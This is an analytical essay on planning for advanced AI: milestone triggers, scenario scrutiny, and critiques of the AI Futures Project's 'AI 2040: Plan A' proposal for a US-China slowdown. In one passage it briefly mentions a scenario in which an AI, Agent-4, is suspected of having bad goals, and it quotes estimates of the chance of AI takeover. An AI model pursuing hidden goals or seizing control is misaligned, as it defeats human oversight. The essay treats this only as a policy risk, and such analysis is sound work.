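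A trigger lets a planner wait for evidence without waiting indefinitely. It consists of an observable sign, a threshold, and an action agreed in advance. Sarma and colleagues propose one trigger for when AI systems can complete several-week software projects by themselves, and another for when they substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. In either case, officials should revise plans that assume advanced AI is far away.

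METR's 12-hour estimate from February 2026 would reach two working weeks (80 hours) in about January 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in about September 2027 if it doubled every seven. The Government Office for Science says there were already early signs of AI handling tasks that last weeks. But METR's existing tasks are too short to confirm this, and OpenAI estimated that its own agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours in October, so the evidence that AI can handle multiweek projects is weak. The trigger also needs to specify a success rate, because a company could announce one successful three-week project without disclosing twenty failures.

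The 50% threshold is harder to check. METR's investigation at Anthropic implied that AI had made research about 1.7 times as fast by November. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, AI's share would be 41%, since 1 − 1/1.7 is 0.41. The real share could be lower if AI also speeds up the work people still do, or higher if automated work takes time and supervision. The share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks, hours or lines of code. The threshold may be close, but two honest auditors using this definition could disagree about whether a company had crossed it.

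The AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines that month without waiting for either threshold to be reached. Planners who watched only for these two signs would have reacted later.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to set in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances. This is hard to reconcile with their call for explicit triggers unless the agreed action is only to reassess the plan, and a government that promises only to reassess can easily find a reason to do nothing.

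One compromise is to make the decision automatic and leave its content open. An invented example:

> If an independent tester finds that AI completes at least ten of twenty software projects that would each take a skilled person three weeks, the security minister will decide within 14 days whether to order stronger protection at AI companies, and will publish the reasons.

The right sign to act on depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what an AI model can do before it is released, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They would base help for workers on layoffs, wages and productivity. They would support research continuously, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

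Planners also have to allow for the time a response takes. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. If legislators began work on a law when the coder appeared and took two years to pass it, the law would come 15 months after superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment insurance and retraining, which take years to set up. A government can wait for layoffs before it pays out, but the system has to exist already. Checking the signs once a year may also be too slow, since four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025.

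### Scenario scrutiny

Triggers help planners decide when to act, but the action they prepared could still be bad. The AI Futures Project recommends scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. Unlike scenario planning, which is used to explore several futures, scenario scrutiny is used to find where a single policy stops working.

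Writing a scenario can reveal that an attractive proposal has little detail. Someone writing about "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, has to decide which countries vote, who owns the computers and what happens when the members disagree. A person who can't answer these questions may support democracy in general without having a specific plan.

Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. For example, some would retrain workers displaced by AI, as governments have often done when jobs disappeared. But in a scenario where AI automates all office work, displaced workers look for manual jobs while automated researchers improve robots, and then the manual jobs start to disappear too. The writer has to explain how many jobs are left and for how long. AI Futures Project concludes that retraining would be a bad response to AGI, though this depends on robots improving quickly. If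 the improvement took twenty years, many people could finish their careers in the jobs they had retrained for.

A sensible policy can also fail to address the main danger. AI Futures Project imagines legal liability for AI companies in *AI 2027*, at a point where OpenBrain suspects that its AI, Agent-4, has bad goals and OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it gives OpenBrain little reason to pause now. The project accepts that liability could work better if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, because courts would still exist and could make companies pay. The exercise is then useful even if nobody changes their mind about liability, because the two sides learn that they disagree about the main danger.

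The best example comes from the writing of *Plan A*. AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Each government would need to check that the other had stopped, but much of the technology for this did not exist. The writers added, earlier in the story, an emergency programme to develop it, similar to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now. If they had only argued for a pause in the abstract, they might not have noticed the problem until negotiations started.

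Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to a construction bid, where a blueprint helps a client reject a bad builder but doesn't guarantee a good building. A determined writer can invent a scenario in which almost any policy works. For a small policy, the project suggests starting with the future you expect and asking how much you had to distort it before the policy made a difference. Another safeguard would be to let an opponent of the policy write the events, while a supporter chooses only what the government does.

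The method also assumes that actors respond sensibly to incentives. A reader of AI Futures Project's article objected that this assumption fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. A scenario writer can give a reason for such behaviour, but an impulsive leader could take the story in many directions, and a policy that works in one version may fail in another.

AI Futures Project admits four costs:

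- Readers get stuck on details. A story can't easily include the sentence "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so a guess looks the same as a firm belief.
- A scenario takes longer to read than a list of recommendations, which matters to a busy official.
- Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about parts they skipped.
- They may also become attached to one path.

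The project considers the last of these perhaps the biggest risk. Its remedies are outside reviewers and more scenarios with different starting points. These help, but a team that needs a year to write one detailed scenario can't write many. One-page scenarios, which the project considers better than nothing, would let a department test a policy against ten futures in the time it takes to perfect one detailed scenario.

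### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The largest test of the method is *AI 2040: Plan A*, the prescriptive scenario from July 2026. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but presents its effects as predictions.

The recommendation depends on several premises, and someone who rejects them has little reason to accept such a drastic plan. AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead or to slow down voluntarily, and it thinks people would lose control if the race continued. It also thinks that even if companies made AI obedient, a tiny group could end up in command of the world's only superintelligences.

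Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, lays out the main steps:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to a deal, declare their computing power, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training |
| 2030 | Training resumes under joint rules, with most of the world taking part |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and companies stop making it more capable |
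| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence |

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the four principles behind the joint rules. Governments prevent a rapid intelligence explosion to gain time. Companies publish their training methods and safety techniques, though data centres that serve customers stay private. Several companies in several countries reach a similar level. Progress has to be reversible, so if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began.

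Hamamoto describes one version of this threat in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, Canada and the United States would try to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its machines in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would lose its own computers, so neither would want to break it.

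Verification depends on chips because only a few factories make the advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the project, *Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China used the remaining 1.5% for a secret military project, *Plan A* calculates that it would take China more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This gives the deal time to work, but not unlimited time, because arms-control treaties break down and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide.

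More than a dozen supplements cover verification, secret projects, the economy, what happens if the deal weakens, and other details. The economic estimates are easy to criticize. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario included such growth. The case for slowing AI down doesn't depend on this figure, which matters more to the promise that governments could pay everyone a large income after AI takes most jobs.

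Astral Codex Ten says *Plan A* should serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the policy leads and whether the result is better than *Plan A*. It could also give governments a starting point if an AI crisis began and they had no plan of their own.

### Would China and America agree?

*Plan A* assumes that America makes good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to get around the deal. This assumption is reasonable in advice to American officials, who can choose to follow it. It becomes less reasonable over time, because America will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and the deal will last only if the winner of each keeps it. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, the deal would have only a 64% chance of surviving both elections, before accounting for any changes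 in China.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States would reject the terms that would attract China, which are access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as an attempt to hold it back. Better inspections can't solve this, because they show whether a country is keeping its promises but don't give it a reason to make them. Friedman also criticises the idea that Chinese leaders will change their position once they understand what is at stake, since they may understand and still see their interests differently.

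*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan never explains how the United States and China would settle disagreements. In the story's 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until China gives in. International agreements usually try to set a procedure for settling such disputes, but this one would leave two rivals able to wreck each other's economies with no agreed steps to take first.

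The review adds that nuclear deterrence worked partly because radar could detect a missile launch. Nobody has an equally clear signal that AI is about to become dangerous, so experts would have to judge, and they often disagree. A government might also suspect that its rival would use the threat for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute.

One of *Plan A*'s authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. He argued that even without one, countries that could see each other's research would be better off than they are now. The review had also doubted that China would feel it was losing. He replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more.

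This reply is only partly convincing, because a deal needs both governments to be willing at the same time. America may refuse if it leads by a year, and so may China if it takes the lead. A deal is probably most likely when both sides think they could lose. So an organiser who wanted to improve *Plan A* could ask for a timeline in which neither country knows who is ahead.

Privacy is another problem because inspectors could gain access to most of what people ask AI systems, and the review expresses doubt that governments would keep promises not to look. The author replied that the plan would still work if it guaranteed privacy for much more of people's AI use. That may be true, but a government could keep the inspections and drop the guarantee.

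*Plan A*'s authors don't expect it to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them gave it a 3–15% chance and gave "Plan D", in which companies race at nearly full speed, a 25–50% chance. In a comment to Axios that Zvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kokotajlo said it was right to recommend what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but an organisation with limited time also has to ask which recommendation would help most. Lifland's estimates, which he calls very uncertain, allow a rough comparison:

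| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Plan A, an international slowdown | 72% |
| Plan C+, a shorter slowdown through American regulation | 45% |
| Plan D, the race | 25% |

Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance by 47 percentage points, and moving it to Plan C+ raises it by 20. A year of campaigning that made Plan C+ 2.35 points more likely would therefore be as useful as one that made Plan A one point more likely (47 ÷ 20). That seems possible, because American regulation needs no agreement with China. The project moved in this direction in August, when it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation and said, according to Hamamoto, that it might be better to start there and seek international cooperation afterwards.

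### What is known about results

The UK has used AI scenarios more systematically than most governments. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand, but it is describing its own work. The Department of Health and Social Care chose three scenarios from the 2026 set, which shows that officials adapted the set but not that doing so led to a better decision.

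There seems to be no independent study of whether the UK scenarios changed any policy. Continued demand for them is mild evidence that officials find them helpful, but it could also mean that departments want to look prepared or that participants enjoy workshops more than ordinary meetings. Better evidence would be a record of the plan before and after the exercise, with the reason for each change.

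Companies have used scenarios for much longer, but the evidence on whether scenarios improve their performance is also weak. Shell's success in 1973 is a single case, and most accounts of it come from people who had worked there. A comparison of many companies would help only if it accounted for Naik's point that well-run companies may be more likely to adopt scenario planning.

For example, suppose half of all companies are well run and earn a 10% return, and the rest earn 4%. Sixty per cent of the well-run companies use scenarios, and 20% of the others do. The users will earn 8.5% on average and the non-users 6%, even if scenarios have no effect. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would credit scenario planning with 2.5 percentage points that came from good management.

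Schoemaker's experiment with business students is somewhat better evidence, because he measured the same people before and after they worked with scenarios. But wider ranges don't show that the students would choose better investments, or that a cabinet minister would react the same way.

Forecasts have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers have historically underused them. They recommend that senior officials lead the work of combining forecasts with scenario planning, since this rarely happens by itself. The advice is plausible, but it too rests more on experience than on controlled tests.

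The clearest result of scenario scrutiny comes from AI Futures Project, which reports that writing *Plan A* made verification technology a higher priority. The change was specific, and the writers know best why they changed their minds, but this is one case reported by people who were promoting the method. Kokotajlo's testimony before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 shows only that the project's ideas reached Congress.

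The Government Office for Science could run a stronger test at little cost. If 40 policy teams asked for help with the scenarios and it had staff to help only 20, it could choose between them by lottery. A year later, outside reviewers who didn't know which teams had received help could compare all 40 plans. They could check whether each plan covered more than one future and included a trigger, and how much of it the team had to rewrite when AI progress surprised them.
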